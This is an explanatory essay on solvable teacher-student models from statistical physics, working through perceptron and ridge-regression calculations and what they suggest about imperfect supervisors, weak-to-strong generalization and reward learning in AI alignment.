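# What solvable teacher-student models from statistical physics can and cannot teach AI alignment

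## The teacher-student setup and its terms

A teacher-student model is a learning problem simple enough to solve exactly. One network, the teacher, labels random inputs. Another network, the student, receives the inputs and labels but not the teacher's weights, and has to learn the teacher's labeling rule. When the inputs have very many dimensions, researchers can derive a formula for the student's error using methods from statistical physics, which derives the properties of a gas or a magnet from its many particles. Physicists built the first such models in the late 1980s to study how neural networks learn. Since 2023, researchers have also applied them to AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend.

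Teacher-student models are useful for alignment because they represent the intended behaviour as a known list of numbers, so the student's distance from it can be calculated. Nobody can write down the intended behaviour of a real system as a function and measure a model's distance from it. *Statistical physics of inference* (Zdeborová and Krzakala, 2015) describes the general setup, in which the teacher draws hidden values, generates data from them, and gives the student the data with full, partial or no information about how it was generated. A student with full and correct information can reach the lowest possible error. If the information is wrong or missing, the student is "mismatched", and most alignment questions concern students of this kind.

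### The perceptron and the overlap

The simplest case is the perceptron, a network with no hidden layers. An input x is a list of d numbers, each drawn independently from a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The teacher has a fixed vector of d weights, w\*. It multiplies each input number by the matching weight, adds up the products, and outputs the sign of the sum, +1 or −1. This divides the input space in two along a flat boundary perpendicular to w\*. The student has the same form but its own weights w, which a learning rule sets using n labelled examples. The student's generalization error, or simply its error, is the probability that it disagrees with the teacher on a new random input.

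The length of a weight vector has no effect on the sign of the sum, so only directions matter. The overlap R is the cosine of the angle θ between the student's vector and the teacher's. (Many papers call this quantity "alignment", which has nothing to do with AI alignment.) R alone fixes the error, by a short argument which Horner and Kühn (1996), in *Neural Networks*, give as a picture:

1. The two outputs depend on x only through the two sums w\*·x and w·x. Everything that matters about x is therefore its shadow on the plane containing w\* and w. The other d − 2 dimensions drop out.
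2. Gaussian inputs have no preferred direction, so the shadow is equally likely to point anywhere around the circle.
3. In the plane, each network's boundary is a straight line through the centre, at right angles to its weight vector. The two lines cross at the angle θ.
4. The networks disagree only when the shadow falls between the lines, in one of two opposite wedges of angle θ. The wedges take up 2θ out of a full circle of 2π.

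The error is therefore θ/π, or

error = arccos(R)/π.

A student with R = 0 has learned nothing and is wrong half the time. At R = 0.5 the angle is 60 degrees and the error is one third. The error falls to 14% at R = 0.9 and is still 4.5% at R = 0.99. As R approaches 1, the error shrinks only as the square root of 1 − R, so halving the error requires cutting 1 − R to a quarter of its value. Physicists call a quantity like R an order parameter, meaning one of the few numbers that determine the error of a very large model, regardless of its individual weights.

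The formula depends on the second step, which fails in an example from Engel and Van den Broeck's *Statistical Mechanics of Learning*, the standard textbook. They train a perceptron with 20 inputs to identify the larger of two ten-digit binary numbers. The correct weights are powers of two, so the leading digits matter far more than the last ones. If a student has the correct three leading weights for each number and zeros elsewhere, its overlap is 0.992, and the formula gives an error of 4.0%. But the two numbers have the same three leading digits in one case out of eight. The student can then only guess, so its actual error is one sixteenth, or 6.25%. With inputs of ±1, the formula becomes exact only when there are many inputs and no small group of weights dominates.

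### From the number of examples to the error

What remains is to find R from the amount of data. For one learning rule this takes a few lines. The Hebb rule, named after the psychologist Donald Hebb, adds up all the training inputs, each multiplied by its label, and uses the sum as the student's weight vector. Horner and Kühn split every input into a part along the teacher's direction and a part at right angles to it. After multiplication by the label, the parts along the teacher all point the same way, so their sum grows in proportion to n. The perpendicular parts point in random directions and mostly cancel: their sum is a random walk, whose length grows only as the square root of n. The student's direction thus turns slowly towards the teacher's. With the constants filled in,

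error = (1/π) · arctan √(π/2a), where a = n/d.

| Examples per input dimension (a) | Overlap R | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.24 | 42% |
| 1 | 0.62 | 29% |
| 10 | 0.93 | 12% |
| 100 | 0.99 | 4.0% |

The numbers n and d enter only through their ratio a, the sample ratio. Ten thousand examples in a thousand dimensions give the same 12% as ten million examples in a million dimensions. (Physics papers usually write the ratio as α, with P or M for the examples and N for the dimension.)

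Other learning rules use the same data better. The Hebb student's error falls as 1/√a, and it never gets all of its training examples right. For students that get them all right, the error falls as 1/a. Horner and Kühn quote 0.62/a for the average over all perceptrons consistent with the training set, 0.57/a for the one whose boundary stays as far as possible from the examples, and 0.44/a for the best predictor of any kind, which no single perceptron can implement. At a = 100, the average consistent student is wrong about 0.6% of the time, compared with 4% for the Hebb student.

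All these formulas hold in the proportional limit, in which n and d both grow without bound while a stays fixed. Traditional statistics held the number of unknowns fixed while the data grew, which in a problem like this drives the error to zero and leaves little to study. *Statistical mechanics of learning from examples* (Seung, Sompolinsky and Tishby, 1992) showed that the proportional limit is the natural one for large networks, because the number of examples generally has to grow in step with the number of adjustable weights for the error to drop noticeably. The limit also removes the differences between training sets, which in a small problem may be much more informative in one case than in another. For the Hebb student, the variation in R between training sets shrinks roughly as 1/√d, so in high dimension nearly every training set leads to the same error, and the average over training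 sets also describes a single run. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) compares this use of a limit to the ideal gas law, which physicists derive for infinitely many particles and apply to ordinary containers of gas.

The modeler chooses which quantity goes to infinity, however, and that choice changes the result. Bocchi, Negri and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization properties of the token perceptron*, estimate that typical language models handle 10⁵ to 10⁶ tokens (words or pieces of words) per sequence but represent each token with only 10³ to 10⁴ numbers. They therefore let the sequence length go to infinity and keep the size of each token's representation finite. In one version of their model, the label is a direction in a k-dimensional space instead of a sign. Each example then gives k − 1 exact equations for the k² weights at each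 position, and the student recovers the teacher perfectly once it has more than k²/(k − 1) examples per position, or about 11 when k = 10. A perceptron trained only on signs gets inequalities instead of equations, and its error stays above zero at every finite sample ratio.

### What "solvable" means

A model is solvable when a calculation gives the typical value of its error, constants included, for a stated kind of data and a stated learning rule. Mainstream learning theory has mostly sought guarantees that the error stays below some bound for every data distribution. Carleo, Cirac and colleagues (2019), in *Machine learning and the physical sciences*, regard the two approaches as complementary. A worst-case bound applies widely but may be far above the actual error. For example, Zhang and colleagues showed in 2016 that standard image classifiers can fit completely random labels, and the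 existing bounds were useless for networks that flexible, although the same networks generalize well when the labels are real. An exact average-case formula avoids this looseness, but it guarantees nothing about data other than the kind it assumes.

Results described as exact have not always been proved. Most of the classic ones come from the replica method, a calculation from the physics of disordered materials that averages over random training sets using steps that lack a full mathematical justification. Researchers proved the physicists' formulas for large classes of teacher-student models only in the late 2010s.

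### From Gardner to language models

The tradition began when physicists noticed that neural networks, like disordered magnets, consist of many simple interacting parts. John Hopfield's 1982 model of associative memory prompted the first calculations. In 1987 and 1988, Elizabeth Gardner applied the replica method to the weights of a perceptron to calculate how many random input-label pairs it can store. In 1989, she and Bernard Derrida studied a perceptron that learns from another perceptron's labels. Géza Györgyi found in 1990 that learning can be abrupt, with the student in some models passing from poor to good generalization at a definite sample ratio. Carleo and colleagues say this work peaked in the early 1990s and judge that it had little influence on machine learning at the time, because machine learning theorists wanted guarantees that didn't depend on the data distribution.

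From about 2010, deep networks with far more weights than training examples won one competition after another, and after 2015 the failure of the standard bounds to explain this sent researchers back to average-case calculations. The solvable models have grown since then. Cui (2024), in *High-dimensional learning of narrow neural networks*, treats perceptrons, autoencoders (networks that compress and reconstruct their input) and attention layers, the central component of language models, as cases of one solvable model with a few hidden units. This model is still much simpler than a full language model. Simon and colleagues list rigorous foundations for AI safety among the goals of a mature theory, but don't claim that this goal has been reached.

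### Oversight, rewards, policies and distillation

Four ideas from alignment recur in these models, and each has a simple counterpart among the vectors.

Human oversight means that people check what an AI system does and correct it, by labelling answers, choosing the better of two, or blocking an action. People make mistakes and can be fooled, so some of their labels are wrong. A model of oversight therefore needs a third vector, the supervisor, which gives the student imperfect labels in place of the teacher's. If the supervisor's overlap with the teacher is 0.9, its labels are wrong 14% of the time. Even with unlimited data, a Hebb student trained on those labels ends up pointing exactly along the supervisor's vector, with the same 14% error. Whether other students can do better than their supervisor is the question of weak-to-strong generalization, in which a strong model trains on a weaker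 one's labels.

A policy assigns a probability to each possible action in a given situation. For a language model, the situation is the text so far and the action is the next piece of text. Reinforcement learning changes the policy to increase its reward, a number that scores its actions.

No such score exists for most of what people want from an AI system, so developers train a reward model, a function that scores outputs, usually on human judgements of which of two answers is better. In the solvable versions, the teacher is the true reward and the student is the reward model. The overlap still measures how well the two agree on random inputs. But once developers optimize a policy for high scores, the inputs that matter are no longer random, and the overlap may be a much poorer measure of agreement on them.

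Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, often a small model on the outputs of a large one. Papers on distillation call the model that supplies the outputs the "teacher". Its outputs can be wrong, so it is normally a supervisor (a source of imperfect labels) rather than the source of truth.

### Number, shape and mechanism

A result about a perceptron with Gaussian inputs can hold for a language model in three senses, even though no language model is such a perceptron. Each sense requires different evidence.

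A model's result can carry over as a number, as when the formula gives 12% at a sample ratio of 10 and someone measures 12%. This is the most demanding claim, because the data, the learning rule and the size of the system must all be close to what the calculation assumes. In the binary-number perceptron, a modest departure from the assumptions shifts the result by half. Numerical predictions do sometimes succeed. Simon and colleagues describe a regime in which a very wide network barely changes its internal features during training, and there the theory predicts the test error accurately once it accounts for the structure of the actual data. Gaussian universality, the finding that some learning curves depend on the data only through their means and covariances, widens the range of data for which such agreement is possible.

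A solvable model's result can carry over as the shape of a curve, such as an error that falls as a power of the sample size, drops suddenly, or rises before it falls. The constants may be wrong, and the drop or peak may occur at a different place. In double descent, for example, test error climbs as the number of parameters approaches the number of training examples, then falls again as more parameters are added. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (Lavie, Levi and Kahn, 2026) reproduces this by fitting polynomials to a simple curve, and deep networks show the same rise and fall. Testing a shape requires varying some quantity over a wide range, since a single measurement fits many curves.

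A result can also carry over as a mechanism, meaning that the same cause operates in the model and in the real system. In networks without nonlinearities, gradient descent learns stronger patterns in the data before weaker ones. Simon and colleagues report that ordinary networks also often learn simpler functions before more complex ones. This similarity is useful even if the times and curves don't match, because it gives experimenters something to look for. They can test the mechanism by removing the supposed cause and checking whether the effect disappears.

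A theory that succeeds in one of these senses may fail in the others. For example, the theory of wide networks with nearly frozen features reproduces the shape of the double descent curve, but it often greatly overestimates how many examples a real network needs, because real networks learn new features. A developer who used it to decide how much data to collect could collect far too much.

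## Choosing what the teacher, the student and the error stand for

The perceptron formulas assume that the labels are correct, that the student has the same form as the teacher, and that new inputs come from the same distribution as the training inputs. The modeler chooses these assumptions, and each one simplifies the mathematics but rules out some question about alignment. Five choices matter most, in addition to the assumption that inputs are Gaussian.

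### One vector or two for truth and supervisor

If the teacher stands for both the supervisor and the truth, a single overlap between teacher and student gives the student's error. This suits tasks whose answers a computer can check, such as arithmetic. But pleasing the supervisor and being right then mean the same thing, so we can't use the model to predict whether a student will surpass its supervisor or inherit its faults.

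Adding a second vector separates the truth from the supervisor, but the model then needs more overlaps. Utsumi, Miyoshi and Okada (2007), in *Statistical Mechanics of Nonlinear On-line Learning for Ensemble Teachers*, track the overlaps between truth and supervisor, supervisor and student, and truth and student. Only the last determines the student's actual error. A developer who has only the supervisor's labels can measure how well the student agrees with the supervisor, but not how well it agrees with the truth.

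Giving the judge its own vector can change the practical advice about how many candidate answers to draw. *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (Halder and Pehlevan, 2025) models a trained system that draws k candidate answers and a judge that favours those closest to its own answer. More candidates always reduce the error when the judge's vector is near the truth, but when it is far off, the error falls and then rises, so there is a best number of candidates. If the judge's vector matches the truth exactly and the judge always picks the closest candidate, the error falls as 1/k².

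The student's assumptions about its labels also matter. Zdeborová and Krzakala show that a student with full and correct information about how the data were generated can calculate its own expected error from the data alone. This generally fails when the information is wrong, as it is for a student that treats a faulty supervisor's labels as correct.

### Whether the student can represent the truth

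In most models, the student has the same form as the teacher, so some setting of its weights reproduces the truth exactly. Any remaining error then comes from the supervisor, the learning rule or a shortage of data, which makes the effect of supervision easy to isolate. The assumption also fits a central worry in alignment, that future systems will be able to do tasks that their human supervisors can't check. But it excludes students that cannot express the intended behaviour.

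Such a student can get worse with more examples, even when every label is correct. Inoue, Nishimori and Kabashima, in *On-line learning of non-monotonic rules by simple perceptron*, study a teacher whose answer reverses for strong inputs. It answers +1 when the weighted sum is between 0 and a threshold, −1 when the sum is above the threshold, and the opposite for negative sums. No perceptron can reproduce this rule. With the threshold at 0.5, a student trained by the Hebb rule learns a vector that points almost opposite to the teacher's. By their formulas, its error falls to about 29% at an overlap of −0.905, then rises to 38% as further examples push the overlap towards −1. A student that found the teacher's vector exactly would have an error of 62%.

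Guarantees also weaken when the student cannot represent the truth. For a class of regression problems, Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024) prove in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* that a student that can represent the truth improves on its supervisor by at least as much as the two disagree. If the student cannot, the guaranteed improvement is smaller by an amount that grows with the student's best achievable error.

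Whether the student can represent the supervisor's mistakes can matter more than how large those mistakes are. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) describes two cases in which the supervisors have the same average squared error, 5, but the student's squared error is 3 in one case and 6 in the other. In the better case, the supervisors' largest error lies in a direction that the student cannot represent, so the student filters it out.

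### Random and systematic errors

Two supervisors can each be wrong on 20.5% of inputs in different ways. The biased supervisor consistently applies a slightly wrong rule. Its weight vector v has overlap 0.8 with the true vector w\*, an angle of 36.9 degrees, so it mislabels arccos(0.8)/π = 20.5% of inputs. The careless supervisor uses w\* but flips 20.5% of its labels at random. Both would get the same score against an answer key.

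A Hebb student can be trained on each. Its weight vector is a sum of label times input, so the average of that product determines the vector's final direction.

1. With the biased supervisor's labels, everything at right angles to v cancels on average. The average product is a vector of length √(2/π) along v.
2. With the careless supervisor's labels, 79.5% of the products point along w\* on average and 20.5% point the opposite way. The average lies along w\*, with length (1 − 2 × 0.205)·√(2/π), which is 0.59 times the length in step 1.
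3. In both cases the random scatter around the average matters less and less as n grows, as it did with correct labels, so with enough data the student points along the average.

The biased supervisor's student converges to v, with an overlap of 0.8 and an error of 20.5% for ever. The careless supervisor's student converges to the truth. Random flips shorten the average without turning it, so they only cost data: the student needs 1/0.59², or about 2.9, times as many examples as it would with correct labels. At a finite sample ratio a, the overlaps with the truth are

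biased: R = 0.8 / √(1 + π/2a)

careless: R = 1 / √(1 + π/(2a · 0.59²))

| Examples per input dimension (a) | Student's error, biased supervisor | Student's error, careless supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 36% |
| 10 | 23% | 19% |
| 100 | 21% | 6.7% |
| 1,000 | 20.5% | 2.1% |
| unlimited | 20.5% | 0% |

With little data the order reverses. Below about 3.6 examples per dimension, the biased supervisor produces the better student. Linear regression has the same structure. *Teacher Supervision, Fixed Representations and Calibration* (2026) gives the student's excess error exactly as

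δᵀΣδ + τ²d/(n − d − 1),

where δ is the fixed difference between the supervisor's weights and the true ones, Σ is the covariance of the inputs and τ² is the variance of the supervisor's random error. The second term vanishes as n grows and the first never does. A supervisor with a bias but little noise therefore beats unbiased, noisier data only while examples are scarce.

Nothing in the training data reveals the bias. A perceptron can fit every label from the biased supervisor, while the careless supervisor's labels contradict the true rule a fifth of the time. The careless supervisor also answers a repeated question differently about 33% of the time and the biased one never does, so a consistency check would wrongly favour the biased supervisor. Li and Cai prove a related limit on choosing among supervisors. They construct two situations that look identical without correct labels, although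 the best weights for two supervisors are 5/8 and 3/8 in one and 3/8 and 5/8 in the other.

Errors that are systematic in each supervisor can still average out over many. Suppose K supervisors each have overlap R_B with the truth and overlap q with one another. Utsumi and colleagues find that a Hebb student trained on all of them ends at

R = R_B / √(q + (1 − q)/K).

Hiring more human labellers helps to the extent that they make different mistakes. A student trained by a single supervisor with R_B = 0.8 also reaches 0.8. With ten such supervisors whose errors are independent (q = 0.64), the student reaches 0.973 and is wrong on 7.4% of inputs. But if the supervisors share misconceptions, so that q is 0.8, the student is still wrong on 14.8% of inputs even with an unlimited number of them.

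In the most independent case, each label comes from a freshly drawn vector with overlap 0.8. These labels are wrong 20.5% of the time, but Rae, Sollich and Coolen show in *On-Line Learning with Restricted Training Sets* that these errors harm a Hebb student only as much as flipping 10% of labels at random would. They do less harm because they cluster near the true boundary, where an input contributes little to the sum along w\*.

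But the careless supervisor's advantage depends on the learning rule. The classic perceptron rule changes the weights only when the student disagrees with a label, and always by the same amount. According to the equations of Inoue and colleagues, a student using this rule on randomly flipped labels stalls at an overlap of 1 − 2λ, where λ is the fraction flipped. Here the overlap is 0.59, which gives an error of 30%. That is worse than the error in the labels themselves, and worse than the 20.5% that the same rule reaches with the biased supervisor. The Hebb student avoids this because its weight vector keeps growing, so each new step turns it less. With the perceptron rule, the flipped labels stop the vector from growing and keep turning it away from the correct direction.

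The contrast also appears in language models. Burns and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, trained linear classifiers on a GPT-4-family model's internal representation of science questions. The supervisors used only some of the features and the students could use more, so a student could imitate its supervisor exactly. These students barely improved on their supervisors. When the researchers instead flipped correct labels at random until they matched the supervisors' accuracy, the students were much more accurate than their labels. In another test, the researchers made imitation trivial by writing the supervisor's answer into each prompt. The students then closed 0.2% of the gap between the supervisor and a student trained on correct labels, compared with about 20% on the original tasks. These results support the mechanism but don't test the perceptron's quantitative results.

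Random error remains popular because one number describes it. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) explains that in reinforcement learning with an automatic checker, random errors multiply the training signal by 1 minus the rate of false acceptances minus the rate of false rejections. If both rates are λ, this is the factor 1 − 2λ that shortened the Hebb student's average. A model of random error leaves out exploitation, because a system can learn to exploit a checker that wrongly favors a certain format or keyword but can't learn to trigger random errors. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) reports that systematic checker errors can slow the training of language models, halt it at a mediocre level or make it collapse, and notes that earlier experiments mostly used random flips. Human labels contain both kinds of error, according to *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026), so a realistic supervisor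 needs both a wrong vector and noise.

### Using each example once or many times

In one-pass learning, the student trains on each example only once. Every new input is then independent of the current weights, so a few equations for the overlaps can describe all of training. The method also works when the supervisor changes during training. In *Statistical Mechanics of On-line Learning when a Moving Teacher Goes around*, Urakami, Miyoshi and Okada let the supervisor keep learning from a true rule that it cannot represent. A student that takes small steps becomes more accurate than this supervisor for a while, but eventually has the same error.

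One-pass models leave out memorization. Every training example is new to the student, so it also serves as a test example, and training error cannot differ from test error. Studying the gap between the two requires a fixed training set that the student reuses, as when a developer trains a model repeatedly on the same few thousand human judgements.

Reusing examples changes what random error means. Rae and colleagues have the careless supervisor label each example once, before training starts, so a wrong label stays wrong every time the student returns to it. With ten examples per dimension, the Hebb student's error settles at the 19% in the table above, however long it trains. Only new examples average out the flipped labels. The mathematics is also harder, because the weights become correlated with the examples the student has already seen. Rae and colleagues solve the model exactly for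 the Hebb rule, but their solution does not extend to other learning rules.

### Where to measure the error

Most teacher-student calculations measure error on new inputs from the training distribution, as developers do when they hold back part of their data for testing. But a trained system's outputs often change the inputs it receives next, for example when it steers a conversation in a new direction.

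The biased supervisor's student is wrong only on inputs between the boundaries of v and w\*, which make up 20.5% of the training distribution. If the system's own behaviour moved most inputs into that region, the student would be wrong most of the time, even though its overlap had not changed.

A model with rewards does not necessarily include this effect. In *The RL Perceptron* (Patel, Lee and colleagues, 2023), the teacher is a perfect policy, and the student makes a series of decisions and typically receives a reward only at the end. This captures the difficulty of learning from sparse feedback. But to keep the model solvable, the researchers assume that an action does not influence the next input, which excludes any shift that the student causes.

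Higuchi, Kawata and colleagues (2026) include such a shift in *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization*. Their teacher is a true reward that depends on one hidden direction, and the student learns it from noisy scores. They then build a new policy that favours outputs with high learned reward, and measure how much true reward it obtains. Their result is looser than an exact curve because it only bounds the lost reward.

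### Model ingredients for three alignment problems

Oversight, reward learning and generalization need different combinations of these ingredients. In the generalization problem, the supervisor may label every example correctly, but its labels don't determine what the student should do on other inputs.

| Ingredient | Oversight | Reward learning | Generalization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher (truth) | Correct answer | True reward | Intended behaviour on all inputs |
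| Supervisor | Separate vector, overlap below 1 | Source of scores or comparisons | Can equal the truth, but labels only some inputs |
| Student | Model trained on the supervisor's labels | Reward model, which then shapes a policy | Model for which several rules fit the labels |
| Supervisor's errors | Systematic, partly shared among supervisors | Random noise, plus any bias of the judges | None needed |
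| Use of examples | Once for learning curves, repeatedly for memorization | Usually a limited set, reused | Either |
| Where to measure error | New inputs from the training distribution | Outputs of the optimized policy | Inputs the supervisor never labelled |

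## Calculating the final error: replicas and random matrices

The Hebb student's error took a few lines to derive because its weight vector is a plain sum over the training examples. Most students minimize a loss, a measure of how badly they fit the data, so each of their weights depends on all the examples at once. Two techniques can still give the final error. The replica method handles many kinds of student but includes steps that lack a general proof. Random-matrix theory is rigorous, but in its simplest form it needs an explicit formula for the trained weights. Both work for ridge regression and give the same answer.

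In ridge regression the labels are numbers instead of signs. The teacher labels an input x with w\*·x plus random noise of variance τ². The student picks the weights w that minimize

average of (w·x − y)² over the n training examples + λ|w|².

The second term penalizes long weight vectors, and statisticians call its strength λ the ridge. The error now depends on the length of the weight vector as well as its direction, so the overlap alone no longer determines it. The excess error E is the average squared difference between the student's output and the noise-free label on a new input. For the Gaussian inputs used so far, E = |w − w\*|². A student that always outputs 0 has E = |w\*|², the squared signal, written S below.

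### From all possible students to a few overlaps

Bordelon, Shan and colleagues (2021), in *Replica Method for the Machine Learning Theorist*, solve this model with replicas. They begin by considering every possible student at once and weighting each by how well it fits. Let L(w) be n times the loss above. A student w gets the weight exp(−βL(w)/2), and the total over all students is the partition function,

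Z = ∫ exp(−βL(w)/2) dw.

As the constant β grows, the best-fitting student outweighs all others, so taking β to infinity recovers ordinary training. To find the average of some quantity over students, such as the squared distance from the teacher, we add J times that quantity to the exponent and differentiate log Z with respect to J at J = 0.

Z also depends on the training set, and its average over training sets would be misleading. Bordelon and colleagues illustrate why with coin flips. A number that starts at 1 and doubles with every head in 100 flips typically ends near 2⁵⁰, since about 50 flips are heads. Its average over all runs is 1.5¹⁰⁰, about 360 times larger, because rare runs with unusually many heads dominate the average. The logarithm is proportional to the number of heads, so its average describes a typical run. Similarly, log Z divided by d is almost the same for nearly all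 large training sets, while Z often varies enormously.

The average of a logarithm is hard to calculate, but averages of powers are easier. The replica method therefore uses the identity

⟨log Z⟩ = limit of (1/m) log⟨Zᵐ⟩ as m → 0,

where the angle brackets mean an average over training sets. In the coin example, the average of the m-th power is ((1 + 2ᵐ)/2)¹⁰⁰. At m = 1 this is the misleading 1.5¹⁰⁰. As m shrinks to 0, the right-hand side of the identity tends to 50 log 2, which is the logarithm of the typical value.

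For a whole number m, Zᵐ is the partition function of m copies of the student, or replicas, that all see the same training set. Let u_a = w_a − w\* be the error vector of copy a. On any one example, copy a misses the label by u_a·x minus the noise. Over random examples the m misses are jointly Gaussian, and the covariance between copies a and b is Q_ab + τ², where

Q_ab = u_a·u_b.

The average over one example is then a standard Gaussian integral equal to det(I + βG)^(−1/2), where G is the matrix with entries Q_ab + τ². The average over n independent examples is the n-th power of this. The result no longer involves the inputs, and the m·d weights enter only through the overlaps among the error vectors and, because of the ridge term, each copy's overlap with the teacher. The copies, which were independent before the averaging, are now coupled because they share a training set.

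To let m go to zero, we need a form of Q that makes sense for any m. Under the replica-symmetric assumption, all copies are interchangeable, so every diagonal entry of Q equals the excess error E and every off-diagonal entry equals a single value q. As β grows, all copies converge to the same best student, so q approaches E and E − q shrinks as V/β. V measures how loosely the data constrain the student.

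What remains is an integral over a handful of numbers, and its integrand is an exponential with an exponent proportional to d. The exponent weighs how well students with given overlaps fit the data against how many such students there are. When d is very large, one point where the exponent is stationary, the saddle point, dominates the integral. Setting the derivatives to zero gives the saddle-point equations, which for this model reduce to

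1/V = aλ + a/(1 + V)

E = S(aλV)² + a(E + τ²)V²/(1 + V)².

The upper equation gives V from the sample ratio a and the ridge, and the lower one then gives E. In terms of κ = λ(1 + V), the solution is

E = (Sκ² + τ²/a) / ((1 + κ)² − 1/a).

### Heuristic steps and proofs

Loureiro (2024), in *Four lectures on Statistical Physics of Learning*, identifies two steps that keep the method from being rigorous. The calculation takes the dimension to infinity before m goes to 0, whereas the identity requires the opposite order. It also derives a formula for whole numbers of copies and then uses it for m close to 0, although a function's values at whole numbers do not determine its values elsewhere. For instance, adding sin(πm) to the function would leave its values at whole numbers the same but change the limit.

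Replica symmetry is the further assumption that two students drawn independently for the same training set almost always have the same overlap. This is natural when the students scatter around a single centre, because random deviations in high dimension are nearly perpendicular. The assumption fails if the loss has many separate valleys, because two students from one valley overlap more than two from different valleys, and a single q cannot describe both. The simplest repair, one-step replica symmetry breaking, uses two overlap values. *Learning by Steering the Neural Dynamics* (2025) recommends checking that a symmetric solution is stable, respects physical constraints and agrees with simulations, but warns that a more general assumption might still reveal a better solution.

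Mathematicians have proved replica symmetry for Bayes-optimal students, which have full and correct information about how the data arose. Given the data, the teacher's vector is distributed like a random draw from the student's posterior distribution, so two such draws overlap with each other, on average, as much as either overlaps with the teacher. In *Understanding Phase Transitions via Mutual Information and MMSE*, Reeves and Pfister (2019) describe their proof of the replica prediction for linear labels with noise. In *Optimal Errors and Phase Transitions in High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models*, Barbier, Krzakala and colleagues (2017) proved the formulas for labels that are almost any function of one weighted sum, with or without noise. Their theorem covers the perceptron and settles decades-old conjectures, including one that the best possible student of a perceptron whose weights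 are all +1 or −1 jumps to perfect learning at about 1.249 examples per dimension.

A student that takes a biased supervisor's labels as correct is not Bayes-optimal, so these theorems do not apply to it. For such students, the useful proofs concern convex training, where the loss has a single valley, as in ridge or logistic regression. *Asymptotic Errors for Teacher-Student Convex Generalized Linear Models* (2020) proves the replica formula for this kind of training, and *Learning curves of generic features maps for realistic datasets* (2021) extends the proof to students that see different features of the input from those the teacher uses. The replica method also has a good record on convex problems that have no proof of their own. *Learning Linear Regression with Low-Rank Tasks in-Context* (2025) reports no known case in which the method has led to contradictory results.

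Training a neural network's hidden layers usually makes the loss non-convex, which makes the formulas less certain. *Asymptotics of Non-Convex Generalized Linear Models in High-Dimensions* (2025) proves them for some non-convex losses, but only where replica symmetry holds. Replica symmetry can hold even when nothing guarantees it. *A Flatness-Generalization Relation in the Teacher-Student Tree-Committee Machine* (2026) studies a two-layer network in which each hidden unit receives its own part of the input. For regression, the replica-symmetric solution closely matched gradient-descent experiments, although the loss is non-convex and the student is not Bayes-optimal.

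### Random matrices and the renormalized ridge

Ridge regression does not need replicas, because calculus gives the trained weights directly. Atanasov, Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan (2024), in *Scaling and renormalization in high-dimensional regression*, start from that formula. Without label noise, the part of the teacher that the student misses is

w\* − w = λ(Σ̂ + λI)⁻¹w\*,

where Σ̂ is the covariance matrix of the n training inputs. Noise adds a similar term. All the randomness of the inputs enters through Σ̂. In traditional statistics, with d fixed, Σ̂ approaches the true covariance Σ as data accumulate. In the proportional limit it never does. Even if the inputs truly have variance 1 in every direction, the variances along the principal directions of the sample range from (1 − 1/√a)² to (1 + 1/√a)² for a above 1. At a = 2 that is from 0.09 to 2.9.

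A deterministic equivalent replaces the random matrix with a fixed one:

Σ̂(Σ̂ + λI)⁻¹ ≃ Σ(Σ + κI)⁻¹.

The individual matrices may differ, but the averages that enter the error agree in the limit. On the right, the true covariance has replaced the sample covariance, and a larger number κ has replaced λ. This κ is the renormalized ridge. It solves

κ = λ / (1 − D/a),

where D is the average of c/(c + κ) over all directions and c is the true variance in each direction. When every c is 1, κ is the same as in the replica calculation, and so is the error.

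The renormalized ridge κ is the student's effective penalty after accounting for the shortage of data. Averaged over training sets, the student's weight along a direction of variance c is c/(c + κ) times the teacher's. The student therefore learns directions whose variance is well above κ and mostly misses those well below it. When there are fewer examples than dimensions, κ stays positive even as the ridge λ goes to 0. Infinitely many students then fit the data perfectly, and taking λ to 0 gives the one with the shortest weight vector.

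For example, suppose that a tenth of the directions have variance 1, the rest have variance 0.01, and the teacher weights all of them equally. With a = 0.5, no noise and a vanishing ridge, κ is 0.0124. On average, the student recovers 99% of the teacher's weight along the high-variance directions and 45% along the others. Its excess error is about 6% of the squared signal on inputs like those in training, but would be 50% if new inputs had variance 1 in every direction. A student can therefore get a good test score even if it has learned poorly the directions that varied little in the training data.

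In many real datasets, the variances fall as a power law. If the k-th largest variance is proportional to k^(−b), with b above 1, then κ falls as n^(−b) when the ridge is negligible, so the student resolves roughly the n directions with the largest variance. Atanasov and colleagues derive power-law learning curves from this, similar in shape to the scaling laws of large neural networks.

A developer can also use the renormalized ridge κ to predict the test error without test data. If both errors include label noise, the test error is (κ/λ)² times the training error, and the developer can estimate κ/λ from the training inputs alone. Statisticians call this estimate of the test error generalized cross-validation. But it predicts the error on new labels from the same source, so it cannot reveal a supervisor's bias.

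### Double descent in numbers

With a vanishing ridge and equal variance in every direction, κ tends to 0 when a is above 1 and to 1/a − 1 when a is below 1. The excess error becomes

E = τ²/(a − 1) for a above 1,

E = (1 − a)S + τ²a/(1 − a) for a below 1.

The upper formula is the large-d limit of the noise term τ²d/(n − d − 1) from the comparison of biased and noisy supervisors. The table uses a squared signal of 1 and a noise variance of 0.25. Its last column sets the ridge penalty to the value that minimizes the error, λ = τ²/(aS).

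| Examples per dimension (a) | Error from missing signal | Error from noise | Excess error, no ridge | Excess error, best ridge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.03 | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 2.25 | 2.35 | 0.43 |
| 1.1 | 0 | 2.50 | 2.50 | 0.35 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.18 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 |

Without a ridge, the error falls to 0.75 at a = 0.5, climbs without limit as a approaches 1, and then falls again. This is double descent in the number of examples. At 1.1 examples per dimension, the student has more than twice as much data as at 0.5, but its error is more than three times as large and 2.5 times that of a student that always answers 0.

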